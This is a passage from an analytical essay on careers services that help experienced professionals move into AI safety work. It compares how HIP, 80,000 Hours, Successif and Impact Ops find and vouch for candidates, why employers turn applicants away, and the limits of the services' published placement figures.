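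Advisers also have a conflict of interest that a headhunter avoids. They want the advisee to succeed, and they have come to like her by the time they recommend her. Employers soon stop listening to an adviser who praises everyone, so an honest "she's excellent with people, but I can't judge her technical work" is better for later advisees as well as for the employer.

### A recruiter that runs the whole hiring round

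Employers pay Impact Ops to run hiring rounds, which involves much more than sending names. It was founded in April 2023 and supported more than 80 rounds in its first two years, alongside work on finance, legal set-up and other operations for nonprofits. It helped the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance recruit for three positions: a senior technology policy specialist, an executive assistant and an operations manager. Konrad Seifert, one of the institute's leaders, said he never felt the need to double-check Impact Ops's work.

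Recruiters working for AI safety clients look for candidates, design the tests applicants take, and advise on pay, including how an offer compares with pay at frontier AI companies. According to Impact Ops' *Senior Recruitment Specialist*, a June 2026 advertisement for one such recruiter, most strong candidates in the field aren't actively looking for a job. Recruiters therefore have to keep in touch with people for months before a suitable vacancy appears. Directories work poorly for these candidates, who have little reason to sign up.

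There is a good case for outsourcing recruitment. Abraham Rowe (2025) argues in *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* that recruitment may be the most important function in a growing organisation, but that talented recruiters are very hard to find in this field and rarely want to stay in the role. A nonprofit that fills three posts a year also couldn't keep a good recruiter busy, while Impact Ops can share one among many clients.

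Eighty rounds in two years is about ten a quarter, far fewer than the 187 searches by 80,000 Hours. But a round includes assessing candidates, which takes much longer than finding them, and by the end the recruiter has seen people do some of the work.

### Who starts, who vouches and who pays

| Service | Who starts the search | Who vouches for the candidate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP's directory | The employer | Usually nobody; for Top Candidates, another employer | HIP's donors |
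| HIP's referrals | The employer | HIP staff | HIP's donors |
| 80,000 Hours headhunting | The employer | A headhunter, mainly from written records | 80,000 Hours' donors |
| Successif's matching | The advisee or the employer | An adviser who knows her | Mainly Successif's donors |
| Impact Ops | The employer | A recruiter who has helped to test her | The employer |

Employers start most of these searches, which puts people with unusual backgrounds at a disadvantage. A manager who has only worked with researchers will describe a researcher when asked what she needs. A headhunter can question that description, but only an adviser has the job of starting with the candidate and working out which employer should want to hire them.

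Who pays for a service also affects which employers it helps. A donor-funded service can focus on the organisations it thinks most important, including those that can't afford recruiters, as 80,000 Hours did when it chose to concentrate on top organisations. Impact Ops mostly has to work for clients who can afford it. But those clients can leave if the work is bad, while an employer who gets a poor list for free may ignore it without saying why. One reader of the 80,000 Hours recruiter's account doubted that a hiring manager would give someone working for free more than about one meeting. 80,000 Hours now gets less than half an hour on the phone with a hiring manager, but it worked with 79 organisations in one quarter, which suggests that most managers find the call a fair exchange.

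### Why employers don't simply pass candidates on

Employers that have already assessed a candidate often know the most about them, and many applicants agree to let those employers share what they know with other organisations. Anaeli V. gave this permission on every application that asked for it, but no other organisation ever contacted her. Some sharing happens privately. In a comment on her post, Rowe wrote that he gets three to five emails a month asking him to suggest candidates, and that he typically passes on runners-up from similar hiring rounds who have agreed to it. This works well for employers who know whom to ask, but new organisations don't. Candidates don't know whom to ask either, and they can't tell whether anyone has recommended them.

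Employers have to look in many places to search thoroughly. *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* suggests more than fifteen, including Impact Ops, the recruiters at 80,000 Hours, a mentoring charity's records, the past applicants of several fellowships and a number of Slack groups. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI safety please* (2026), the director of Frame, a programme for people who communicate about AI safety, complains that getting names from another organisation's applicant pool takes too many steps, even when all the applicants have consented. The candidates then have to apply to Frame and answer similar questions again. The director built a prototype of a shared tool over a weekend.

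Building the software is easier than running the service, as Rowe had found the year before. Working with a funder, he explored a common application for EA and AI organisations and surveyed several dozen of them. About 20 said they would use it, at least for operations jobs. He estimated that a shared application with vetting would save employers a total of 500 to 1,350 hours a year, but that running it well would take more hours than it saved. Employers also wanted to keep recruiting through their own channels, and an easier form would bring in more applications to review.

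Rowe counted only the hours of employers and of whoever ran the system. Applicants would save time too, possibly a lot, so the idea might still be worthwhile for the field as a whole. But applicants don't decide how employers hire, and employers had another objection that is harder to answer. A candidate wrongly rejected by one organisation can still get a job at another, but if one team vets everyone, its mistake means that every employer loses her. Most of the employers who would have trusted Rowe's team to do the vetting were ones it had already helped with hiring.

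That suggests starting with evidence that employers can check. HIP already lists where people were finalists, so a recruiter can ask those organisations what they thought. Constellation has gone further in examining candidates. Its *Talent Fellows / Contractors* advertises for people to review more than 10,000 applications, using technical interviews, code reviews and reference calls, and to match the best candidates with safety organisations. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons to make it easier for organisations to share candidate profiles. Its success will depend more on whether hiring managers believe what other organisations have written in the profiles than on how many profiles it holds.

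## Why employers turn experienced applicants away

A directory, headhunter or adviser can bring a candidate to an employer's notice, but the employer decides whether to hire her. Employers reject most applicants for AI safety jobs, including many with long and successful careers. These experienced applicants are often baffled, because they applied after reading that the field needed people like them.

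The most detailed account of these applicants' experience is an interview study that two career-changers published in 2026. They spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to get into AI safety, and to seven people who led organisations or worked on finding and placing talent. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, some for more than 30, in fields such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had attempted.

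Most of the 18 interviewees got in touch through an earlier article by the interviewers, which had suggested that AI safety had no reliable way in for experienced generalists. Someone who had found a job within a month would have had little reason to respond. The interviewers did not separate people who had already moved from those still trying, so the study gives no success rate. The interviewers were also trying to enter the field, and acknowledged that this could make them too ready to see a problem. A difficulty that seven people mentioned may also have affected others who didn't bring it up. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these problems occur, but only weak evidence of how common they are.

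### What the applicants ran into

One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 56 hours. One interviewee put the actual time at 30 seconds per CV. In that time a reader will mostly pick out employers and programmes she already knows, and an outsider's CV may contain none of them.

Later stages can favour insiders too. Five of the people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test values but mostly tested familiarity with the community, for example by asking which events a candidate had attended or checking whether she used the right vocabulary. Three organisations said they had trouble judging credentials from elsewhere. One person who matched candidates with jobs had been asked to look for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, though nobody had defined any of these.

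Nine of the applicants did not know what employers were looking for. One, who had worked on products for ten years, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. Another kept rewriting the description of the same experience, depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence.

Some had trouble working out what the jobs were. Four said that job titles and terms did not match those in other industries, so a specialist might never find the right advertisement. Five had seen several jobs combined into one, apparently because an organisation had listed all the work nobody was doing and advertised for one person to do it.

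The longest hiring process in the study, for a job managing a small team, had eight stages and took eight months. It included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The applicant would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior job in another industry. Another candidate completed weeks of forms and tests, then found that the final interviewer did not know what was in them. Tests that require several days in person are especially hard for people who need a visa or must take leave from a current job.

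Seven interviewees complained about the lack of feedback. A rejected candidate often can't tell whether she lacked a skill, explained herself badly or applied in the wrong month, and each would call for a different response. One organisation has tried sending everyone rejected at the same stage a summary of common weaknesses. That takes far less time than writing individual feedback, and would at least let her see whether any of those weaknesses might be hers.

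Seven of the 18 interviewees came to feel they could not keep going. Some had run short of money, and some no longer knew whether trying was worthwhile. One described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". At least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move while supporting families. Three had obtained a transition grant or a paid fellowship.

### Other accounts from 2025 and 2026

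In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026) describes six months in which she treated her paid work as a web designer "like a side project". Two advising services told her that the field needed her skills, although she rarely saw those skills listed on job boards. She worked unpaid for two organisations, redesigning an events page for one and rebuilding the whole website of the other. By June she had promising leads but no contract.

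Marais had repeatedly heard that she should write in public to show she understood the field. She doubted this was a good use of time for, say, an operations specialist. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed and said he would rather see clear evidence of success at the job. By that standard Marais had done the right thing, since an employer can look at the websites. An operations manager has more trouble showing such evidence because her best work is usually confidential or invisible.

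Another reader of Marais's account, Leonie W, had been looking for an operations job in high-impact organisations for over six months and had been out of work for 15 months. Peter Drotos, who works in hardware, wrote in an April 2025 comment that he had spent five to 15 hours a week on his move for two years, or between 500 and 1,600 hours in total. He was still waiting for an offer that met his own standard.

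Even people who know the EA community well can struggle to get hired. In *Applying to EA orgs?*, a new recruiter at AIM, the organisation behind Charity Entrepreneurship, recalls applying to 16 EA organisations and spending more than 100 hours on the search before getting the job. The recruiter had already held four part-time roles in EA and sat on the board of an EA organisation for two years. Some of what outsiders put down to prejudice against them is therefore probably just heavy competition.

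### What applying costs

The interview study includes a rough estimate of the time that applicants lose. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, or about a year of full-time work, and the person hired spends only four of those hours. Even if 90% of the applications were careless AI output that took almost no time, the other 50 people would still have spent 200 hours.

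Four hours is probably too much for someone who gets no further than the application form and far too little for a finalist. The table uses made-up but plausible numbers for a four-stage hiring round.

| Stage | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Work test | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Interviews | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Two-day work trial | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| Whole round | | | 778 |

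On these numbers, almost two-thirds of the time goes into the first form, which gives the employer the least information. A 15-minute form would bring the total down to 403 hours without changing any later stage. But forms tend to get longer because the employer hardly notices the extra time applicants spend on them. An extra 20-minute essay question takes applicants 167 hours in total, while a reader may only glance at most of the answers. Five interviewees said applications took much longer than employers had estimated.

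The hours can be worthwhile if they lead to a better hire. Someone who is 20% more productive than the person a quick process would have chosen makes up 2,000 hours in five years, and 778 hours in about two. That is reasonable for the field if the extra stages do find such people. It is still bad for an applicant who goes through ten of these rounds without an offer, and experienced applicants have less spare time than students do.

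### Why employers are so careful

Some résumés now match the job advertisement so exactly that hiring teams doubt they are genuine. One recruiter in the interview study phoned applicants who could not talk about the experience listed on their résumés. This hurts honest applicants too, because a résumé that fits the job well may now arouse suspicion instead of counting as good evidence.

Work tests have also given employers reason to distrust impressive careers. One organisation found that people with strong operational résumés did surprisingly badly in trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well because they prioritised sensibly, worked thoroughly and used independent judgement. Outsiders should generally welcome a work test, since it lets them show what they can do to people who have never heard of their employer. But the test has to match the job. Another interviewee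 described a test that focused on different skills from those emphasised in the job description.

A bad hire does more damage in a small team. Most of the employers that BlueDot interviewed had fewer than 50 staff and wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. Technical organisations also have little room for hiring mistakes because of the shortage of supervisors that MATS Research described. If an organisation has two experienced supervisors and one of them spends a day a week correcting a new colleague's work, it loses a tenth of its capacity to supervise, and the colleague's work may still be poor.

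A reference from a trusted colleague counts for more with these employers than credentials, interviews or even publications, because somebody who has worked with the candidate knows how much help she needed. But a 45-year-old from another profession may have twenty excellent references from people the employer has never heard of.

Firing someone can also count against an organisation with funders, who care about how it treats staff, as the blogger gergo (2025) points out in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*. Some employers in the interview study would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. A reader who had worked in finance and professional services found this odd, because firms there accept the occasional bad hire as a normal part of business and worry more about vacancies.

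A bad hire harms a team of eight much more than a large bank, but so does an empty post, and eight months is a long time for people who think that dangerous AI may be only a few years away. An employer should compare the two harms for each job, because a mistake with a bookkeeper is fairly easy to correct, while a mistake with a research director could set the organisation back by a year.

#### How much an outsider needs to know

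According to gergo, experienced people are often rejected at the first stage because they lack "context", by which he means knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations, people and culture. He describes a highly skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was rejected immediately and could not understand why. After attending an EA conference, the person told him, "Oh, I get it now."

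His reading list for newcomers has more than twenty concepts and nine books or collections, plus the views of the field's leaders and opponents. One commenter thought the list of people and things to know was too long. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small group in AI safety and governance, replied to gergo that he needed candidates to have thought seriously about AI risk and to believe that powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, but didn't care whether they knew the insiders' language. Kristoffersson's test seems better, since a person can pass it without knowing terms like "takeoff speed".

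Employers disagree about how long the rest takes to learn. In the first round of the same interview project, several people said a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks. One organisation hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and that person soon made the organisation much more efficient. But an organiser of a residency for generalists has argued that programme managers in small organisations make strategic decisions almost every week, and that newcomers often get them wrong. In his experience, people can take months to learn enough, and some never do.

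Both views are plausible because they concern different jobs, as in the distinction between hard and soft ops. gergo expects context to matter less in information security, operations and communications than in fieldbuilding, strategy or senior management. A security engineer from a bank could probably start work after a few weeks of reading.

Employers sometimes make the worse mistake of treating ignorance of the field as a lack of commitment to it. One reader of the interview study, who had worked in public health for over 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees were too rigid to fit in. Yet the governance employers who spoke to MATS Research wanted people with direct government experience.

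Age may also count against applicants. For senior jobs that need a lot of context, gergo expects employers to prefer a less experienced insider to an older professional who might argue about which risks matter, on the theory that older people change their minds less easily. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter, called this ageism and said he had often encountered it in EA. Patrick Gruban of Successif, who had just turned 50, said he had not and had found people open to his ideas. An employer who uses age to guess at stubbornness is discriminating by age, which is unlawful in many countries. The employer could instead ask candidates about a time they changed their minds.

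### Whether the field is short of candidates or of jobs

In response to HIP's funding request, Tony Gao said that more people seemed to want high-impact jobs than there were jobs, and asked whether HIP was spending donors' money to add to an oversupply. Two years later, a reader of Marais's account argued similarly that if employers badly needed generalists, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to become one. The reader thought the field sounded more like publishing.

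Few jobs are advertised. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open positions at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June, excluding frontier AI companies. About 46% had senior titles. The count covers only organisations whose vacancies a computer can read automatically, and it misses jobs that aren't advertised. Barnes, in a comment on gergo's post, estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the movement happen without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior ones.

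HIP's reply rests partly on Friedrich's point that the best senior candidate is often much stronger than the next. How far this answers Gao depends on how many serious candidates an employer already has. If a service sends one more who is as likely as any of the others to be the best, her chance of being the best is one in six when the employer already has five candidates and one in 21 when it has 20. The employer gains the difference between her and the runner-up if she is the best, but otherwise gains nothing and has one more person to assess.

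The number of applications is therefore a poor guide to whether another good candidate would help. An employer with 670 applicants may have only three it could hire. One hiring manager in the interview study routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage, which seems to support Gao, although employers had seen impressive candidates go on to fail tests. Friedrich's reply is most convincing for jobs such as chief operating officer, for which employers report very few suitable people. It is much weaker for ordinary research posts that attract dozens of qualified applicants.

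Gao's objection is even stronger when the employer lacks supervisors or money. Sending a better junior candidate to a team with nobody free to train her will not create a job. MATS Research also found that some large organisations had people available to supervise but no permission to increase their headcount. Hiring an experienced researcher who can supervise others, however, lets an organisation take on juniors as well. Services for mid-career people can therefore answer Gao well when they supply such researchers, but they answer him poorly if the people they supply will need a year of close help.

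Friedrich also pointed out that HIP's participants don't all compete for existing jobs. Some set up organisations, advise others, join boards or start companies to give the profits away. A board seat avoids the shortage of vacancies, but it takes a few hours a month and usually pays nothing, so it doesn't help someone who wants to change careers. Friedrich's reply is stronger on founding organisations, which can also create jobs for other people.

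Five of the 18 applicants in the interview study had turned to projects of their own, and three more were considering it. Some had registered organisations or started consultancies. They still needed money, and some found applying for grants much like applying for jobs. One interviewee worried that the field would end up with many disconnected projects when promising existing ones needed more people in order to grow, but also thought that trying many things at once might be the best anyone could do. A service should be careful about recommending this route to someone just because employers have turned her down. Founding a project requires a good idea and a tolerance for risk, and she may have neither but still be an excellent deputy.

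### What services can change, and what only employers can

| Obstacle | What a service can do | What only an employer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar ideas and vocabulary | Teach the ones that matter for the job | Ask about AI risk in ordinary language |
| Confusing job titles | Explain what the employer probably wants | Use standard titles and separate unrelated jobs |
| Jobs that nobody advertises | Introduce the candidate | Look outside its own circle |
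| Long forms and tests | Help her choose where to apply | Shorten them |
| No feedback | Review her application and hold mock interviews | Tell her why it rejected her |
| No reference the employer trusts | Suggest small projects and vouch for what it has seen | Offer a short paid contract |
| Nobody free to supervise | Almost nothing | Hire or promote supervisors |

Advisers help most with the first three reasons. They can also stop people from overcorrecting for the first, as Successif does with advisees who study when they should be applying. Someone who has read four of the nine books probably doesn't need the other five to get an interview for a security job.

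A service could do more about feedback for its advisees as a group than for any one of them. One person in the interview study held back criticism of organisations that also acted as references. If ten of a service's advisees thought one organisation's work test was badly designed, the service could pass this on without naming them. Doing so would take some courage, since the service also depends on that organisation to take its candidates.

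Employers still have much to fix, as their job titles show. Mark Aiken, commenting on Marais's account, observed that a chief of staff sets strategy in some organisations and is essentially an administrative assistant in others. An adviser can ring the employer to find out which it is for a client, but 500 other applicants will have to guess. West wanted a title meaning "highly skilled" but found that "senior" suggested many years of experience. Asking trusted contacts for names would solve this, but he recognised that he would then hire only from his own circle.

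Short contracts, which some hiring managers already consider underused, also let employers take a chance on outsiders. LeahC, another commenter on gergo's post, already connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years of experience to organisations working on policy, and recommends hiring experts for single projects. Such projects suit people who already freelance or can take on extra work. A different reader of Marais's account proposed three-month trials in full-time jobs, but these are much less attractive to somebody who would have to resign from a permanent post first. MATS Research heard a similar suggestion for four-week trials, which would let employers screen four to five times as many candidates, but even four weeks would use up most people's annual leave.

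Employers could also approach experienced people. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, from 2026, recommends choosing people by their record, inviting them to a short workshop and then funding those who want to move. An event called Praxis had tried the first part by inviting champion debaters who hadn't applied. A commenter objected that the difficulty of getting in usefully selects for commitment, but conceded that family obligations can stop committed people too. An eight-month hiring process selects for persistence, but also for savings and free time. An employer would learn more about someone's commitment by asking what she has already given up to work on AI risk.

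## What the published placement figures show

If an AI company hires the bank's security engineer, four services could each fairly say they had helped and report the hire as a placement. Successif might have advised her, HIP might have taken her through its group programme, the 80,000 Hours job board might have shown her the vacancy, and an 80,000 Hours headhunter might then have sent the company her name.

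The table lists the main published counts. One of HIP's totals comes from *High Impact Professionals*, a page on the website of Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give. For comparison, the table also includes Probably Good, which mostly advises people early in their careers.

| Service | People served | Placements | What counted | Period covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
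| HIP, Impact Accelerator Program (IAP) | 130 | 43 | Moves into high-impact careers, any cause | 2024 participants, counted by September 2025 | High Impact Professionals |
| HIP, IAP | 359 | 79 | The same, including founding charities and companies | First seven rounds (2023–2025), counted by May 2026 | High Impact Professionals |
| HIP, all activities | No total | 50+ | High-impact career transitions | 2025 | High Impact Professionals |
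| HIP, all activities | No total | 88 | Career transitions, any cause | "As of 2025" | Giving What We Can |
| HIP, Talent Directory | 4,000+ profiles | 22 | Confirmed hires | April 2023 to September 2025 | High Impact Professionals |
| Successif | Over 200, in over 400 sessions | No total; four offers described | Offers from AI risk organisations | To July 2025 | Successif |
| 80,000 Hours, headhunting | 491 searches | 24 | Placements on which the search had some effect | 2023 to mid-2025 | 80,000 Hours |
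| 80,000 Hours, headhunting | No total | 40+ | People placed in "impactful opportunities" | 2025 to August 2026 | De Santis |
| 80,000 Hours, job board | No total | 142 | Jobs, volunteer projects and grants | 2024 | 80,000 Hours |
| 80,000 Hours, job board | 91 employers surveyed | About 181 | Jobs, fellowships, contracts, volunteer posts and scholarships | Years not stated | 80,000 Hours |
| Probably Good | No total | 85+ | Moves into impactful careers | About 18 months from late 2024 | Probably Good |

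None of these rows gives the number of mid-career people who moved into AI risk work. Successif works with that group, but its July 2025 article gives neither a total nor a success rate. The article mentions practices that "supported a majority of advisees in their transition success", which could mean that most advisees changed jobs, or only that most of those who changed jobs found the practices useful.

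The grant pages of Open Philanthropy, Successif's main funder, don't give placement figures either. Open Philanthropy recommended two early grants totalling $778,570, and in 2024 it recommended another $1,149,000 over two years. Without placement figures, outsiders can't compare Successif with HIP, but their absence isn't evidence that the advising failed, since a funder may well see results that it doesn't publish. The figure of 200 advisees is also hard to interpret, because it may include some of the first 102, most of whom had not named AI safety as an interest.

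### Why the figures cannot be added

HIP's figures of 43, 79 and 50 count some transitions more than once, so their total of 172, about twice the 88 that Giving What We Can reports, is too high. The 79 covers the first seven rounds, which include everyone who took part in 2024, so most or all of the 43 are also among the 79. Someone who joined the programme in 2024 and changed jobs the following March may also be in the figure for 2025.

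The total of 88 doesn't match the other counts either. As of January 2026, HIP knew of 76 transitions from the IAP, and a few months earlier it knew of 22 hires through the directory, which makes 98. Some people probably used both programmes, or the 88 may date from earlier in 2025.

High Impact Professionals (HIP) also revises its figures. In January 2025 it counted 36 career changes for 2024 across all its programmes, but by September it knew of 43 from that year's IAP participants alone. HIP later removed a small number of transitions that never happened, so a total that combines old and new reports will include some moves it no longer counts.

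A smaller revision came in 2026. *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (Friedrich and Wasteson Wallén, 2026) reported 76 transitions among the 359 participants and another 167 people taking concrete steps towards one. High Impact Professionals (HIP) used the same figures to recruit through LessWrong until applications closed in February. By May there were 79 transitions but only 160 people taking steps. The combined total had fallen from 243 to 239, so at least four people had dropped out of both groups. Perhaps they had given up, or HIP had reassessed their plans and judged them less favourably.

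The two headhunting figures overlap as well. 80,000 Hours already knew of 15 cases from 2025 when it published its mid-2025 review, and both the 24 and the "more than 40" probably include them. Counting them once leaves roughly 49 people since 2023, though the reports use different words for what they counted. The job board's 181 newly discovered placements can't be added to the 142 for 2024 to get an annual figure, because the update doesn't say in which years those 181 people found their positions.

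Different services can also count the same person. Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) describes Simon Ling, a children's doctor who was considering large charities when someone at 80,000 Hours suggested that he apply for the IAP. He joined, then volunteered for an organisation called Clear Solutions. With support from Clear Solutions and HIP, he applied to run High Impact Medicine, a careers group for doctors, and started there in June 2025. Ling had help from three organisations in getting this job. Such overlap is good for job-seekers, but it means that adding up the services' placement figures gives too high a total for the field.

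### How long to wait before counting

High Impact Professionals reported during its fifth round that 38 of the 143 people in its first four rounds (27%) had made a transition. By May 2026 the figure for seven rounds was 22%. The rate could fall even if every round did equally well, because each new round adds people who have barely started looking for jobs. By September 2025, at least about nine months after leaving the programme, 33% of the 2024 participants had made a transition.

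Differences in how long participants had to find jobs do not seem to explain all of the fall, however. By May 2026, the 2025 participants had had about as long as the earlier ones had when HIP reported the 27%, yet their rate was lower. Subtracting the first 143 participants and their 38 transitions from the totals leaves 216 people and 41 transitions for the three rounds held in 2025, a rate of 19%. The real rate for those rounds is probably nearer 14%, because HIP had counted 48 transitions among the 2023 and 2024 participants by September 2025, which leaves only 31 for the 2025 participants.

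Something else may have changed. The rounds doubled in average size, from about 36 people to 72, so HIP may have accepted people with weaker prospects or had less time to help each of them. Jobs may also have become harder to get. Or HIP may have become stricter about what it counts, in which case nothing went wrong. HIP could narrow the possibilities by publishing the share of participants in each round who had moved 12 months after finishing.

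The headhunting figures have a similar problem. 80,000 Hours' 491 searches led to 24 known placements, or about one in 20. But more than half of the searches took place in 2025, many of them probably within weeks of the review, and an employer can easily take months to hire. If all 24 placements came from the 227 searches carried out by the end of 2024, the rate would be slightly more than one in ten. The rate for searches that have had time to produce a hire is probably somewhere between the two.

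80,000 Hours has also estimated a one in six chance that the person an employer hires was on its list. The placement rate could still be much lower, because some people on a list had already applied or were already known to the employer, and some searches end with no hire. The 15 cases from 2025 include only people whom the employer was not otherwise considering and who had not applied by another route.

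Other careers services already use a fixed period for reporting placements. Upwardly Global, an American nonprofit that helps immigrants with professional experience find work, reports that 65% of the job-seekers it serves find a job within 18 months of starting. This rate isn't comparable with HIP's 22%, because Upwardly Global's clients have a different aim. But readers know how long those clients had to find a job, and could compare Upwardly Global's rate from year to year.

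### What counts as a placement

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, called an early HIP figure of 16 high-impact jobs among 49 participants extremely impressive, but he wasn't sure he would agree with HIP's definition of "high-impact" and asked what it was. Friedrich replied that she looked forward to discussing it with him. That was a missed opportunity, because other donors reading the same page had the same reason to ask.

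HIP's examples give some idea of the definition. Participants have joined GiveWell, Charity Entrepreneurship, MATS and the Malaria Consortium, while others have founded charities or started companies to give away the profits. Starting a software company to donate its profits may do a lot of good, but it isn't AI risk work, even if the founder later funds such work.

One of HIP's case studies is about AI, though a single transition leaves much uncertain. HIP reports that the participant had left AI safety three years earlier to concentrate on meditation, and that the IAP restored their motivation. The participant then got a contract with the Utah Office of AI Policy to forecast AI risks and plan for different scenarios. They credited HIP with a pivotal part in this, and later co-founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems might have wellbeing that matters morally.

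This is a success for HIP, and the Utah work clearly concerned AI risk. But the position was a contract role, and the person was returning to a field they already knew, which is much easier than entering it from banking or medicine. The later move to Eleos AI counts as staying in AI risk work only if the term includes the welfare of AI systems, which is a different concern from preventing a catastrophe.

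The two services differ most clearly in how they count volunteering. HIP puts skilled volunteers among the people taking steps towards a high-impact career, while 80,000 Hours counts volunteer projects found through its job board as placements. Someone who redesigns a charity's website unpaid could therefore appear in 80,000 Hours' headline number but not in HIP's. The 80,000 Hours count also includes people who won a place on the MATS research programme. HIP lists MATS as an organisation that participants joined, but does not distinguish staff jobs from fellowships.

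A broader definition of success can multiply a service's reported results. Over about 18 months, Probably Good helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers, more than 190 change their plans, and more than 380 take some positive action, such as donating, attending an event or learning a skill. It rightly reports the three figures separately. HIP could report a success rate of 22% for its 359 participants, or 67% if it included everyone taking steps.

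Funders give services a reason to report higher placement counts. In a 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It assessed its most common kinds of grant, for EA-affiliated advising and fellowships in several countries, by how many transitions each could produce for its budget. That is a reasonable way to compare similar programmes if they all define a transition the same way, but otherwise the programme with the loosest definition has an advantage. HIP deserves some credit for removing doubtful cases from its count.

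### What the totals leave out

HIP's figures cover experienced people moving into any cause, and 80,000 Hours' headhunting figures cover people at any level of experience moving mainly into AI safety and governance. Neither set shows how many experienced people moved into AI risk work.

Of the four organisations that HIP regularly names, only MATS works on AI. The two HIP participants in Coefficient Giving's article went into fish welfare and medical careers advice, though that article deliberately concentrated on global health. Neither list is a fair sample, so the AI share of HIP's 79 transitions could be a tenth or a half. If it is a quarter, and half of the roughly 49 people placed by the headhunters were mid-career, the two services have helped about 45 mid-career people into AI risk work since 2023, or fewer if some used both. Both shares are guesses, but HIP and 80,000 Hours could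 calculate the real ones from records they already keep.

The job board is even harder to interpret because it covers several causes and attracts new graduates as well as directors. It published 5,498 vacancies in 2024, about 39 for each placement 80,000 Hours knew of. For the advising calls, the 80,000 Hours review reports only the number of calls and how useful people found them, so an experienced person deciding whether to apply for one can't look up how often a call leads to a job.

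A count of transitions also doesn't show what kinds of jobs people got. A hospital's director of operations who becomes a junior programme associate counts the same as one who becomes a chief operating officer. Successif's four examples at least give job titles before and after. A school principal who becomes a research manager has probably kept some authority. But Successif says only that the principal and the engineer were offered their new jobs, not whether they took them.

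The totals also don't show who stayed. The 79 people in HIP's count had moved at some point by May 2026, and some may have since gone back to their old profession. It would be useful to know how many still worked on the same problem two years after moving. That would be a better test than whether they stayed in the same job, since young organisations close and good people get better offers. Even that would be an early result. Coefficient Giving finds careers advice harder to evaluate than the rest of its portfolio, partly because the consequences of a career change can take years to become clear.

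### People the services lose track of

Most people have little reason to tell a careers service that they have found a job, especially if they only visited its job board once. 80,000 Hours expects the true number of job-board placements to be up to three times the number it knows about, which would mean as many as 426 in 2024. HIP also believes it never hears about some hires made through its directory. Its known total rose from 12 in late 2024 to 22 in September 2025, but some of the ten additional people may have started work long before HIP heard about them.

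Surveying employers finds many of the people missing from the placement figures. The 80,000 Hours survey of 91 organisations that found the 181 new placements also asked where their best candidates came from. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, applicants from the job board made up about 21% of top candidates. This suggests that the board matters more to employers than the known placements indicate, although they also reported more weak applicants from it than in 2024. The survey can still miss people, because employers may not know that an applicant first saw the job on the board, and 80,000 Hours didn't survey every employer.

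HIP divides known transitions by all participants, so anyone it can't reach counts as not having moved, which can only lower its rate. In May 2026, about 120 of the 359 participants were neither in a new career nor taking steps toward one. Suppose HIP had lost touch with 60 of them. If none of the 60 had moved, HIP's rate of 22% would be right. If they had moved as often as everyone else, the true rate would be 26%, and HIP would have missed about 16 transitions.

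Dividing by the number of people who replied could instead make the rate look too high, because people with good news are probably more willing to answer a survey. HIP's method is more cautious, but its figures would be more informative if HIP also published how many people it had reached.

Services may also overcount placements, and this won't necessarily cancel out the undercounting. A service may record an offer that later falls through, accept a participant's own view of whether a job is high-impact, or count a three-month contract as a career change. Finding more people who changed jobs without telling the service would correct none of these errors. HIP's 79 could be lower than the number of people who changed career after the programme, yet much higher than the number who now have a lasting, paid job in the field.

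Public career profiles would help with both errors. Upwardly Global's *Measuring Impact Through Partnership* explains that the organisation had collected updates from its alumni for 25 years, knowing the results were probably incomplete. The organisation then joined a LinkedIn pilot that matched more than 8,400 records with data on people's later employment. HIP is small enough not to need a partnership, since looking up 359 people at five minutes each would take about 30 hours. Most profiles would show a job title, an employer and a start date. HIP should ask people for permission when they join, and it would still have to contact those who keep no profile or whose new work is unpaid.

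### What a comparable report would contain

Coefficient Giving received 474 applications in its 2026 call and noticed that applicants monitored outcomes in very different ways. It is considering a project to set and share clearer standards. A standard with eight fields would be enough to compare HIP, Successif and 80,000 Hours.

| Field | What the service would record |
|---|---|
| Starting group | Everyone who began in a stated six-month period, including those who dropped out |
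| Follow-up | How many people it reached after 12 and 24 months |
| Type of position | Paid jobs, contracts, fellowships and volunteer posts, each counted separately |
| Cause | Whether the work is mainly meant to reduce catastrophic risk from AI |
| Experience | Years of work before the person used the service |
| Seniority | Job level before and after the move |
| Retention | Whether the person still works on the same problem at 24 months |
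| Other help | Which other services the person used |

A made-up result might read: "Of the 100 people who began in the first half of 2025, we reached 84 after two years. Thirty had taken paid jobs, of which 12 were in AI risk work. Of those 12 people, ten had at least five years' experience, nine were still in the field, and five had also used another service." HIP already contacts its participants every six months, so it would mainly need to add a few questions. Reporting this would be harder for 80,000 Hours, because a headhunter's search starts with a vacancy and has no group of participants to follow. It could instead report how many of the searches from a given half-year had led to a hire from the list a year later.

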